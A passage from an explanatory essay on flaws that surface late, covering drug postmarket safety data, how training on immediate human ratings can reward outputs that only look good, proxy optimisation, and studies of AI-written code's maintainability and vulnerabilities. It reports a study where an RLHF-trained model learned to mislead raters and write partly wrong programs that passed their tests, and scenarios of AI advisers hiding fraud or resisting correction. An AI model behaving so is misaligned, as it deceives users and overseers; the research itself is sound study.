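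The study counted three kinds of formal safety measures as events, rather than injuries to patients: withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and safety communications from the FDA. There were 61 boxed warnings and 59 communications but only three withdrawals. Drug Discovery Trends identifies the withdrawn drugs as Bextra and Zelnorm, which posed risks to the heart and circulation, and Raptiva, which raised the risk of a rare and fatal brain infection. A third of approved drugs had an event, but this does not mean that a third turned out to be bad. The National Academies describe the discovery of new side effects after approval as part of a drug's normal history. Doctors could go on prescribing most of these drugs, with more information than before.

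The 4.2 years don't measure latency either, because they include the time it takes for enough patients to take the drug, for doctors to report injuries, and for the regulator to decide what to do. A drug that injures one patient in 50,000 within a week of the first dose might still take years to attract a warning. A trial of 1,000 people would almost certainly miss that harm because it is rare, even though it appears quickly. The drug figures are therefore more direct evidence that small trials miss rare harms than that harms take a long time to appear. Evidence of long delays comes from longer follow-up. According to *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, an older study found that half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction and the rest came later.

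A newer study, *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026), followed 560 drugs approved from 2001 through 2019 to the end of 2024 and found later safety actions for 130, or 23.2 per cent. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports that 14.5 per cent received a new boxed warning, 13.8 per cent were the subject of a safety communication and 1.4 per cent were withdrawn. The fall from the earlier figure of 32 per cent does not establish that newer drugs are safer, partly because the most recent had been on sale for only about five years.

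Doernberg and colleagues also looked for an effect of a 2007 law that gave the FDA stronger powers to monitor drugs after approval. They found no significant change in the overall time to the first safety action. But among drugs that had one within five years, the median time fell from 3.1 years before the law took effect to 1.8 years afterward. T in the harm expression therefore fell for those drugs, although other changes over the same period may have contributed.

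The share of drugs with a later problem depends heavily on what researchers count. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) reports later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs, or 69 per cent, at a median of 2.2 years. The FDA had approved these drugs early, based on surrogate measures. This is more than twice Downing's figure, but it includes ordinary new warnings on the label. Boxed warnings, safety communications and withdrawals together affected at most 12 of the 52 drugs, or 23 per cent.

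The number of problems found after approval also depends on how closely people look. In the same study, 12 of the 13 drugs whose makers had to include safety analyses in their follow-up studies had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that serious recalls affected 40.0 per cent of high-risk medical devices with a required follow-up study and 22.6 per cent of the rest. Regulators may have required more follow-up where they already expected trouble, but some products probably have clean records because nobody studied them closely.

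### How far the comparison carries over to AI outputs

The formulas apply to any output that many people use separately, such as a program that gives medical or financial advice. The 32 per cent figure applies only to chemicals and biological products that had passed years of laboratory work and human trials, and it counts regulators' decisions. The share of AI-drafted laws or AI-written programs whose flaws appear late could be much higher or much lower.

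Some AI outputs are easier to test than drugs. Engineers can run a program millions of times before release at little cost, and if they find a flaw later, they can often correct it for every user in a day, whereas a doctor cannot take back a dose. For such software, both u and T could be smaller than for a drug.

Policies and institutions are much harder to check before use. A trial of 3,000 patients is informative because the drug acts on each patient separately, whereas a country that adopts a new constitution is a single case. The rule of three does not work for such small numbers. By the exact formula, one success in one attempt is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent, and three successes in three attempts with a rate of up to 63 per cent. People who judge a constitution therefore have to rely mostly on background knowledge. Drug companies use it too, and the European Medicines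 Agency's guideline calls for larger or longer studies when animal tests or related drugs suggest that harm may develop late. It is less clear which earlier cases would serve as a warning about an AI system's ten-year research plan.

Drugs also leave records that most AI outputs do not. Insurance claims show who received a drug and what illnesses followed, and the FDA can search them for a suspected side effect. According to the FDA's *CDER Postmarketing Studies that Used Real-World Evidence*, observational studies of long-term opioid use led to new safety information on the labels in December 2025, long after doctors had begun prescribing these drugs. No comparable records seem to exist for laws, programs or research plans that AI systems have drafted. If a flaw appeared in one long after its adoption, people would have trouble finding others that might share it.

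## How training on immediate approval can favour flaws that appear later

How often an AI system's outputs have flaws that appear later depends partly on how its developers trained it. RLHF relies on ratings that people give immediately. These ratings contain no information about a flaw that will only show in three years, so training does not directly discourage it. Late quality may still improve or worsen during training, depending on how it relates to the quality that raters can see.

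### Choosing the version that looks best

Suppose an output's quality has a visible part, which raters judge perfectly, and a late part, which they cannot see. Across outputs, both parts follow bell curves with the same spread. An AI system writes 16 versions of a program, and the raters keep the one with the best visible part. On average, that version's visible part is about 1.77 standard deviations better than a typical version's.

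The late part of the chosen version depends on the correlation between the two parts, ρ. On average, it changes by 1.77 × ρ standard deviations. If a standard deviation of late quality matters w times as much as one of visible quality, total quality changes by:

1.77 × (1 + wρ)

| Correlation (ρ) | Change in visible part | Change in late part | Total if both matter equally | Total if the late part matters five times as much |
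|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +1.77 | +0.53 | +2.30 | +4.41 |
| 0 | +1.77 | 0 | +1.77 | +1.77 |
| −0.3 | +1.77 | −0.53 | +1.24 | −0.88 |

If visible and late quality have a correlation of −0.3, picking the version that looks best to raters still raises total quality as long as late quality matters less than about 3.3 times as much as visible quality. Above that ratio, the raters would do better to pick a version at random. The ratio may well be higher than that for code that a company reviews in an hour and maintains for fifteen years.

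The quality that raters see immediately is plausibly positively correlated with the quality that appears later, because careful work tends to be good in both respects. The correlation can be negative when the two compete for the same effort. For example, an AI agent with a limited budget can improve a program's main screen or handle rare failures, and raters will see only the screen. The correlation can also be negative when what pleases raters also causes the harm, such as a false assurance that an investment is safe. If the correlation is zero, late flaws are as common as before, but the work looks better, so more people may adopt it and suffer from them.

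Picking one of 16 versions is a crude substitute for training, which adjusts a system over many rounds. In this model, picking from more versions only magnifies the effect. With a correlation of −0.3, picking from 1,000 versions would lower the late part by 0.97, compared with 0.53 for 16. Real training can also lead a system to new ways of pleasing raters, which may change the correlation.

### Approval without correctness

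*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), an early test with human raters, compared small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. After RLHF, their approval rate rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points for answers, depending on the training signal, and by 14.3 points for programs, while the share of correct outputs barely changed.

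The raters also became worse at spotting errors, although nobody had set out to train a misleading model. When the model was trained using ratings of similar answers, raters approved 65.1 per cent of its wrong answers, up from 41.0 per cent before. Their approval of wrong programs rose by 18.3 percentage points. In a pilot study, raters had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests available. It learned to write partly wrong programs that passed the raters' own tests, and its code became harder to read.

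These errors were hidden defects rather than late flaws, because people with more time or a fuller set of tests could have found them. But training on approval does not distinguish between errors that raters miss for lack of time and errors they miss because the effects lie in the future. The models were much weaker than current ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often today's systems mislead people.

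### Rating advice after seeing how it turned out

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied advice whose value depends on what the user does with it. Someone who rates such advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself can distort the prediction. To make this precise, they add up the benefits a person receives in each later period:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)

Here r is the benefit in period t and depends on the state of the world (s) and the person's action (a). The discount factor γ is below 1, so later periods get less weight.

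The foresight value of a conversation is the total value a person expects afterwards, given what they now believe. The hindsight value is the total predicted by a world model, an AI system that predicts events without receiving the conversation as input. If a chatbot falsely tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution, the foresight value rises because the customer expects more from the television. The conversation can affect the hindsight value only through what the customer does, and a customer who needs 8K and buys that television is worse off.

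Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) changes when people give their ratings. A customer talks to a chatbot and decides what to buy, and the world model then simulates the result. The customer sees this result before choosing between two such conversations, and training favours the kind they preferred. A rating given after the rater has seen an output's consequences, real or simulated, is called hindsight feedback.

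Liang and colleagues tested this with a chatbot that gave advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. The chatbot had a table of prices and features for three options, and the customer had to ask about them. During training, a larger language model acted as both the customer and the world model. The researchers scored each decision at 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase lacked a required feature. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

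One shopping chatbot trained on immediate ratings achieved an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' decisions scored −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. When the chatbot was trained on hindsight feedback instead, satisfaction was only 0.41, but the decisions scored 0.18.

Two hundred people then tried shopping chatbots trained in the two ways, each assigned one chatbot and one of ten scenarios. They rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the item met their requirements.

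| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and the one trained with hindsight feedback almost equally, so those ratings could not have identified the better one. Training on immediate ratings also seems to have made such ratings less useful, since they correlated significantly with the quality of the decision only for the chatbot trained with hindsight feedback.

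These differences are large for a small change in procedure. However, participants typically finished the study in under five minutes, and no one had to use a television over a long period. The flaw appeared only a few minutes after the first rating.

Hindsight feedback is also limited when raters see only what followed from their own choice, because they cannot compare it with the alternatives. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight feedback recommended the $950 model as the only suitable one, and the customer bought it. A simulation of that purchase would show that the racks adjust as required, but not that the customer could have saved $180. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that gave raters information about all the options, which is possible in a shop with three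 dishwashers but not for a tax reform.

### When the simulation is wrong

A hindsight rating is only as informative as the outcome the rater sees. In the shop, the world model had little to predict, because the television either had 8K resolution or did not. To test a weaker simulation, Liang and colleagues used the small model they were training as its own world model. The decisions still scored 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger world model and −0.71 with immediate ratings.

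They argue that inaccuracies in the world model do not give the chatbot an incentive to mislead, because the chatbot cannot influence those inaccuracies through what it tells the customer. But even without deception, training will favour a certain kind of output if the world model is always too optimistic about it. For example, a simulator that treats companies as honest taxpayers would make a tax full of loopholes look excellent, and raters who watched the simulation would approve the tax more confidently than if they had only read the bill.

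The example of the 16 versions shows roughly how accurate a simulation has to be. Suppose the visible and late parts have a correlation of −0.3, and the simulator's errors are unrelated to visible quality. Raters choose the version with the highest sum of visible quality and simulated late quality, both on the same scale. If simulated and true late quality have a correlation of 0.5, the late part rises by 0.27 standard deviations, instead of falling by 0.53 as it does without simulation. At 0.3, it does not change on average. At −0.2, where the simulator tends to get things backwards, it falls by 0.61, which is worse than having no simulation. A mediocre forecast can therefore help a great deal, as long as it is better than a guess.

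The simulation also has to look far enough ahead, which can mean many years when outcomes are slow. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight ratings approach ideal ones as the simulated period grows, because the periods left out carry less weight. If each year counts for 90 per cent as much as the year before, a five-year simulation leaves out 59 per cent of the total weight, and it takes 29 years to bring this below 5 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture complicated chains of cause and effect over a long period. Someone reviewing a law or an institution would mostly want to know about those chains.

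### Longer feedback in work from 2026

Much recent work extends the criticism of immediate ratings. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that a single judgement at the time of use can mislead when consequences are delayed, and proposes collecting people's judgements over time. *Position* (2026), a paper about language models and well-being, argues that ratings from one session favour agreement and reassurance. It describes a reported case in which an assistant kept reinforcing a user's sense of progress and urgency over several days while the user slept and ate less and less. Each reply may have seemed helpful, but the harm came from their cumulative effect. Training a model to follow explicit principles does not necessarily solve this problem because, according to *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), such methods still generally assess one output at a time.

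Other researchers have tried to make training account for later outcomes. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a method that predicts several kinds of user behaviour at different times after a response, instead of one immediate reaction. Developers can then see which behaviour a system is exploiting and penalise it. *ReLiveGym* (2026) replaces simulated outcomes with real ones by having AI agents work through weeks of past events. After each replayed day, the agent receives a record of its earlier commitments and what happened. In a second approach, three agents start together, and the researchers drop the weaker ones on days two and seven.

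Replay requires neither waiting nor a simulator. It suits forecasts best, because a forecast made inside a replay does not change the events. But if an agent proposes a new tax, history contains no record of how companies would have responded.

Immediate approval is sometimes a reasonable guide to later quality. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) compares ways of training a recommender system. Training on immediate positive feedback partly improved results over a session and made the system less likely to suggest items that were bad in the longer run. Training directly on session results worked better. In this setting, visible and later quality seem to have been positively correlated, although "later" meant later in the same session.

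### Goals that are easy to measure

In 2019, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described what might happen if a whole society relied on training of this kind. The first part of *What failure looks like* argues that machine learning will make people better at getting what they can measure, which could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". A police force can measure reported crimes, for example, but a fall in reports may mean only that victims have stopped coming forward. Developers can lower the reported figure by trial and error. That method helps much less when the true result is slow or hard to observe, because people then have to understand why an approach should work. In this scenario, easily measured goals crowd out the rest as AI takes over more decisions.

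Some critics find this unlikely because people have coped with powerful new methods before. In the late 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented an efficient way to solve a large class of optimisation problems, and he later used it to plan his own diet. The first result included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next result included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he relied on common sense instead. These critics argue that people try a new tool everywhere, quickly notice where it fails and stop using it there.

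When a computer recommended a diet of vinegar to Dantzig, he could reject it without trying it because the flaw was obvious. If it had produced a pleasant menu that weakened the bones over twenty years, he would probably have followed it.

Critics have also asked why ease of measurement should matter more than other limits on machine learning, such as a shortage of data. For example, a country's GDP provides a few hundred data points at most. But when flaws appear late, difficulty of measurement and shortage of data occur together, because a result that takes ten years to observe also leaves few examples to learn from.

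Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, raised a more serious doubt. He saw little reason why a capable AI system would prefer easily measured goals on tasks that take years to show results. Training a system on such tasks by trial and error is very hard, so developers will probably train it to reason well on quick tasks and then use it on slow ones. People who enter a new field can learn subtle goals from spoken instructions, and a capable AI system might do the same.

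Christiano agreed that this might happen and considered it an open empirical question. But he worried that many of the ways a system could go from planning over 100 days to planning over 10,000 would leave it pursuing a long-term version of the measurable goal it had learned. For example, a system trained to reduce next month's reported crimes might become very good at keeping reports low for decades.

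The RLHS experiments give Ngo's view a little support. A model trained with hindsight feedback on shopping advice alone averaged 0.50 on tests for made-up facts, up from 0.44 before the training. The same model scored 0.43 when trained on immediate ratings instead. The improvement from hindsight feedback carried over to new subjects, but researchers can check the answers to these tests at once. The tests therefore do not show whether good judgement carries over from tasks with quick results to tasks with slow ones.

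Developers can also correct the measure when they learn it was wrong. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* describes a hypothetical future in which people penalise their AI financial advisers whenever a reported profit turns out to be fraudulent. The advisers learn to treat early figures as evidence about the real goal, which includes making sure nothing looks suspicious a year later. This helps with faults that somebody eventually discovers, but an adviser would also avoid the penalty if its fraud never came to light.

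People could presumably change course if they saw that the measures had become misleading. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) examines what might prevent them. Competitors may punish any company or government that holds back, and those who profit may lobby against new rules. Society may come to depend on the AI systems, or the systems may resist correction. People may also disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong, because the figures everyone can measure will probably be improving. This last obstacle is especially relevant to late flaws because it could stop people from acting on a missed fault while they can still undo it. The argument from inspection relies on people doing so when review fails.

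Clarke assumes that AI is responsible for a very large part of the economy and that nobody has found a reliable way to make it pursue what people intend. Under weaker assumptions, the danger of being unable to turn back is smaller. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who commented on the essay, pointed out that human decisions may be no better. He was not sure that people should reject a biased policing algorithm if the alternative is more crime, higher costs and biased officers. Clarke agreed but added that choosing the algorithm might make it harder to replace later.

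### When maximising a proxy does harm

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth asks when it is harmful to maximise a proxy, a simplified measure of what people value. He starts from a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in which the value of a situation depends on several features, the proxy counts only some of them, and limited resources force a choice between them. Maximising the proxy then drives every feature it leaves out to the lowest possible level. If one of these features were any higher, some of its resources could be moved to a feature that counts, which would raise the proxy further.

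One of Neth's examples works well for visible quality (x) and late quality (y). Total quality is x + y, neither can fall below zero, and resources allow any combination that satisfies:

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best combination is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Maximising x alone leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0. For someone who starts with 3 of each, this lowers the total from 6 to 4.25. Someone who starts with 2 of each gains slightly, from 4 to 4.25, but may pass a much better point on the way. With y still at 2, x can rise to 4 before resources run out, giving a total of 6. Raising x from 4 to 4.25 then reduces y from 2 to 0. The correlation between visible and late quality can therefore be harmless early in training and become strongly negative once resources run out.

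Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition under which maximising a proxy becomes harmful. Neth objects that this condition guarantees a loss only if the neglected features can fall far enough, and that it excludes any case with a limit to how bad things can get. He prefers two other conditions. Under "Minimal Balance", every best achievable situation includes more than the minimum of some feature the proxy ignores, so maximising the proxy cannot give the best result. "Actual Balance" requires that some ignored feature is above its minimum now, and that reducing it to the minimum would leave people worse off than they are now, whatever they gained elsewhere. If so, maximising the proxy eventually does more harm than leaving things alone.

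Actual Balance probably holds for a payments system, because no improvement a reviewer can see would make up for losing all long-term reliability. It probably fails for a birthday greeting, which has hardly any quality that becomes visible only later.

The mathematics also assumes that every improvement in a feature uses up resources. If better reasoning improves visible and late quality without using more resources, training on approval may raise both for a long time. The result describes the eventual outcome of maximising a proxy but not how soon the damage begins, so developers who stop training early may avoid that damage.

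Neth considers deliberate early stopping a plausible remedy, in which people optimise the proxy until things get worse, then stop and look for a better one. He notes that this requires knowing whether things are getting worse, which is difficult when the effects are delayed. In the example, training should stop when x reaches 4. If y takes years to show, a developer who continues will see x rise to 4.25 and conclude that training is still working.

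## Long-lived software

Software offers the best evidence on flaws that are discovered late because programmers keep a dated record of their changes. Each commit, or saved change, in a project's code repository records its author, its date and the lines it affected. When somebody finds a fault, researchers can often work out when it entered the code, even if that was twenty years earlier, which few governments could do for a fault in a tax law.

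Long-lived programs also keep changing. All three defects behind the Bank of England's 2014 outage entered its payment system through upgrades. A reviewer therefore has to judge both whether a program works now and whether other people will be able to change it safely for years.

### Code that works but is hard to change

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. A program that passes works on that input today, but the next change to it may still be slow or dangerous to make, because two programs can give identical answers and have very different structures.

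Suppose a payments company charges 2 per cent on card payments and keeps that fee when it refunds a customer. An AI agent writes two functions:

```python
def card_fee(amount):
    return amount * 0.02

def refund(amount):
    return amount - amount * 0.02
```

The tests confirm that the fee on £100 is £2 and the refund is £98. Two years later, the company raises its fee to 3 per cent. An engineer who doesn't know that the second function exists changes the number in the first and updates its test. The company now refunds £98 instead of £97. The old refund test still checks for £98, so it passes.

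The agent could have written the second function differently:

```python
def refund(amount):
    return amount - card_fee(amount)
```

This version would have passed the same tests on the first day, and the engineer would have had to change only one number. The repeated 0.02 is a small piece of technical debt, a shortcut that saves work now but makes later changes harder or riskier. The repetition is easy to see when the two functions are side by side, but they may be forty files apart. The debt is also harmless if the fee never changes, so it is hard for a reviewer to know how much effort to spend removing it.

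Programmers have quick ways to estimate this risk. Static analysis tools examine code without running it and flag code smells, patterns that tend to make a program harder to understand or change. Other tools calculate scores such as cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a function. A company can get these early indicators in seconds, and it hopes they predict costs it will bear over many years.

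### Building on an agent's code

One more direct way to measure how hard code is to maintain is to have somebody change it and see whether they succeed. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, using a method called CodeThread. They started from benchmark tasks that consist of a reported problem in a real project, the project's code at the time, and tests that only a successful fix would pass. For each task, they deleted the contents of the relevant functions and asked an AI agent to rewrite them from a description.

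They kept the agent's version only if it passed every test that the human original passed and still failed the tests for the reported problem. The two versions therefore had the same results on these tests. The same agent then tried to fix the problem twice, starting once from the human version and once from the agent's. Any consistent difference in its success should come from the code it started from.

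The researchers drew on 1,377 tasks from 78 projects and used four models. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate changed when the agent built on agent code instead of human code. It covers the 406 tasks that all four models could attempt in both forms.

| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
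| SWE-Bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The success rate fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons, rose in three and stayed the same in one. The largest fall, from 45.2 to 32.0 per cent, was on SWE-Bench Pro, where a typical task involves longer changes across several files. The FeatBench figures are weak evidence because only 16 of its tasks were common to all four models, so a single task changes the success rate by 6.2 points.

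The pattern is clearer when all the results are combined. In 454 cases, the agent succeeded from one starting point and failed from the other, and in 292 of these it succeeded only on the human code. If the origin of the code made no difference, the expected number would be 227, typically varying by about 11 through chance. The actual variation is somewhat larger because the same task can appear once for each model, but that can't easily explain a gap of 65.

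Patel and colleagues compared the human and agent versions on four standard measures of complexity, and none helped predict which version the agent would fail on. The clearest clue was how the code handled bad input. For example, a human's function might stop with an error when a value was missing, while the agent's function substituted a default and continued without reporting an error. Where the agent had changed this kind of behaviour, the odds that the agent succeeded only with the human version were 1.83 times as high (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92).

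This clue explains only part of the gap. The researchers had a language model trace 262 of the failures, and it linked about a fifth of them to a difference between the agent's first piece of code and the human original. Most of the others remain unexplained. But in 86 per cent of the 262 cases, the agent left its earlier difference from the human code in place when it made the second change, so such differences could build up over a long series of changes, although CodeThread stops after two.

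The comparison may also favour human code because the rest of each project, and the tests that decide success, were developed around the human version. An agent's code can handle missing values sensibly and still fail a test because the project requires different behaviour. Compatibility with the surrounding code is part of what makes a change safe, but this disadvantage might be smaller in a project that agents had written from the start. The models may also have seen the original code and its published fix during training, which would make that fix easier to reproduce on the human version.

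### When people take over the code

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, ran a similar experiment with people and found no such penalty. Of the 151 participants, 95 per cent were professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned these solutions to new participants, who developed them further without AI help.

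The new participants took about as long and produced code of about the same quality whether or not the solution they inherited had been written with AI, with no significant difference on either measure. Further analysis suggested that any advantage from the earlier use of AI was small at most and very uncertain. AI assistance had cut the median time for the first phase by 30.7 per cent, and in this experiment that saving did not seem to create extra work later.

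The two results can both be true because the experiments differ in who wrote the code and who inherited it. Borg and colleagues collected their data in late 2024, mostly before autonomous coding agents were in use. Their developers worked with an assistant and could reject clumsy suggestions, whereas in CodeThread an agent wrote the first version alone. People also inherited the code in the Java experiment, and they may notice and work around an odd default value that would trip up an agent. Patel and colleagues did not test people on agent code because recruiting enough developers would have been too costly.

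The tasks also differed. Code must meet few unstated expectations in a web application written for an experiment, but it may have to meet thousands in a repository that many people have worked on for ten years.

Detecting a small penalty also requires a large sample. Suppose an experiment measures whether people complete a task, and inheriting AI code lowers their success rate from 55 to 50 per cent, a drop of a size common in CodeThread. The researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Borg and colleagues needed fewer because they measured completion time, which provides more information per person than success or failure does. Still, their result is much stronger evidence against a large penalty than against a small one. Small penalties matter in software because a company may build hundreds of later changes on the same code.

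### What happens to AI code in real projects

Experiments like these last hours or days. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) followed AI-written code for longer in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*. They collected 302,579 commits from 6,299 public GitHub repositories, each with an explicit trace of one of five AI coding tools, such as the tool's name in the author field. They ran static analysis on the code immediately before and after each commit and attributed a problem to the AI only if it appeared on a line the commit had changed. They then checked whether the problem remained in the project's latest version.

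The tools detected 484,366 problems. Of these, 89.3 per cent were code smells, 6.0 per cent were errors that could make the program fail, and 4.7 per cent were security weaknesses. Only 9.1 per cent of commits introduced any problem that the tools could detect.

Inspection before use should have caught some of the problems. In one project, an agent passed on an undefined variable, so the program would fail whenever it reached that line. A maintainer fixed it after 42 days. Another problem was closer to a flaw that appears only after long use. In December 2024, an agent added a request to an outside service without a time limit. The code works as long as the service replies, but if the service stops responding, the program may wait forever. The request still had no time limit when the researchers last checked.

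Of the 464,900 problems they could follow, 22.7 per cent were still present. The survival rate depended surprisingly little on age.

| Time since the AI introduced the problem | Problems followed | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

Developers seem to remove most problems within weeks and then leave the rest alone, because far fewer of the oldest ones would remain if they removed problems at a steady rate. But each group in the table comes from a different period, with different projects and tool versions, so the table cannot show how any one group declined. Liu and colleagues also count a problem as gone if somebody deleted or rewrote the whole file for another reason. When they checked samples by hand, about 86 per cent of the reported problems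 were real, and they had classified survival correctly in about 85 per cent of cases.

AI commits also clean up existing code. They fixed 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748, a net reduction of about 7,000. But they introduced about 1.5 security weaknesses for every one they fixed. This difference is consistent with training that rewards visible quality, since untidy code is easier to see than a security weakness, which often depends on what other parts of a program do with the data. But people may also have asked for tidying more often than for security repairs.

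The study has no human baseline, so its figures, including the 22.7 per cent, don't show whether AI code is better or worse than human code. Liu and colleagues chose not to build a baseline because developers can use AI without leaving a trace, so a collection of apparently human commits from 2025 would contain an unknown amount of AI work. They cite earlier research in which code smells in human code also lingered for a long time. Running the same tools on commits from before October 2021, when GitHub released its Copilot assistant, might provide a baseline, although coding habits and programming languages have changed since then.

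Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared 33,596 pull requests from AI agents with 6,618 from people. Later commits removed 7.33 per cent of the functions and classes that agents had introduced, compared with 4.10 per cent for people. The removed code had lasted a median of 3 days if it came from an agent and 34 days if it came from a person.

The rapid removal of some agent-written code does not necessarily mean that the code was throwaway. Pham and Ghaleb suggest that it happened because agents did more work on documentation and tests, which change quickly whoever writes them. Rapid removal can also be a good sign, since a mistake that somebody deletes after three days will not do harm five years later. The pull requests covered only about eight months, so the study provides little information about the more than 90 per cent of agents'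 functions and classes that nobody had removed.

Studying whole projects avoids having to attribute each line to a person or an AI. According to Liu and colleagues, Hao He and other researchers studied 807 GitHub repositories that had adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, and found a temporary increase in development speed and a lasting increase in code complexity. This is roughly the pattern to expect from technical debt, an early gain followed by a continuing burden. But complexity scores failed to predict trouble in CodeThread, so the lasting increase may matter less than it seems.

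### How long faults survive in human code

Security faults are a better human baseline, because researchers have measured how long they last in code that people wrote. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,914 publicly recorded vulnerabilities, or flaws that an attacker could exploit, in 11 open-source projects. On average, about four years passed between the commit that introduced a vulnerability and the commit that fixed it. The average was about two years for the Chromium web browser and seven for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

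Other estimates are similar. GitHub's *Securing the world's software* (2020) found that vulnerabilities typically went undetected for 218 weeks (about four years), though its method probably overstates the time. codeblog (2016) reported an average of roughly five years for more than 550 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

The lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured approximately follow an exponential distribution. If the average is four years, the share of vulnerabilities still in the code after t years is:

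e^(−t/4)

If vulnerability lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of four years, 78 per cent of vulnerabilities remain undiscovered after one year and 8 per cent after ten. Under this distribution, the expected remaining lifetime doesn't depend on age, so a vulnerability that has survived for ten years would be expected to survive for another four. A long record of safe use is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the remaining faults will soon be found.

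Most of the AI commits that Liu and colleagues followed were less than nine months old. If people took as long to find vulnerabilities in AI code as they did in human code, nearly four in five of those introduced in a given month would still be there a year later. Studies of AI code could therefore produce the same results whether that code turns out to be much worse than human code or slightly better. Static analysis helps because it can detect faults before anyone comes across them, but it detects only patterns that its designers thought to include.

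A vulnerability may do no harm for years and then cause great damage within hours once an attacker learns of it. The four years measure how long people used the code with the fault unrepaired, not how long it did harm.

GitHub's figures suggest that most of this time goes on finding the fault. After a vulnerability was disclosed, developers typically took 4.4 weeks to release a fix, and users received an alert about 10 weeks later. Projects that responded quickly then installed the fix in about a week, so for them finding the fault took about 93 per cent of the total time. Many users were much slower, with only about 30 per cent of alerts leading to a repair within a month. Even so, finding faults sooner seemed to be the best way to reduce the time people were exposed to them.

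Fuzzers test software automatically by feeding a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs and checking for crashes. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that introducing fuzzers did not significantly shorten the lifetimes of the memory errors that fuzzers are designed to catch.

### Two old bugs and a new reviewer

In early 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried using an AI agent to review code (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). They gave the agent a program's source code on an isolated computer and a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security vulnerability. The agent read the code, guessed where a fault might be, and ran the program to check. Many copies worked at once, each starting from a different file.

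The oldest fault found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that replied to ordinary internet connections. The fault depends on how two computers track the data sent between them. The sender numbers the bytes, and the receiver acknowledges those that arrive. In 1998, OpenBSD added a feature that lets a receiver acknowledge separate ranges of bytes. If the receiver acknowledges bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, the sender records a "hole" from 11 to 14 and can resend those bytes.

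When a new acknowledgement arrives, the sender goes through its list of holes, deletes any that the acknowledgement fills, and adds a new one to the end if the acknowledgement reveals another gap. Before doing this, OpenBSD checked that the end of the acknowledged range was plausible, but it did not check the start. This first mistake was normally harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.

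The second mistake concerned a list with only one hole. If a single acknowledgement deleted that hole and also caused the program to add a new one, the program tried to attach the new hole to an entry that no longer existed, and the machine crashed. This looked impossible because the two steps required different starting points. To delete the hole, the acknowledgement had to start at or before the beginning of the hole, but to add another, it had to start after the highest byte already acknowledged, which comes later.

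The byte numbers have a fixed size and return to zero after about 4.3 billion. OpenBSD decided which of two numbers came first by subtracting one from the other and checking whether the result was negative. This works only if the numbers are less than half that range apart.

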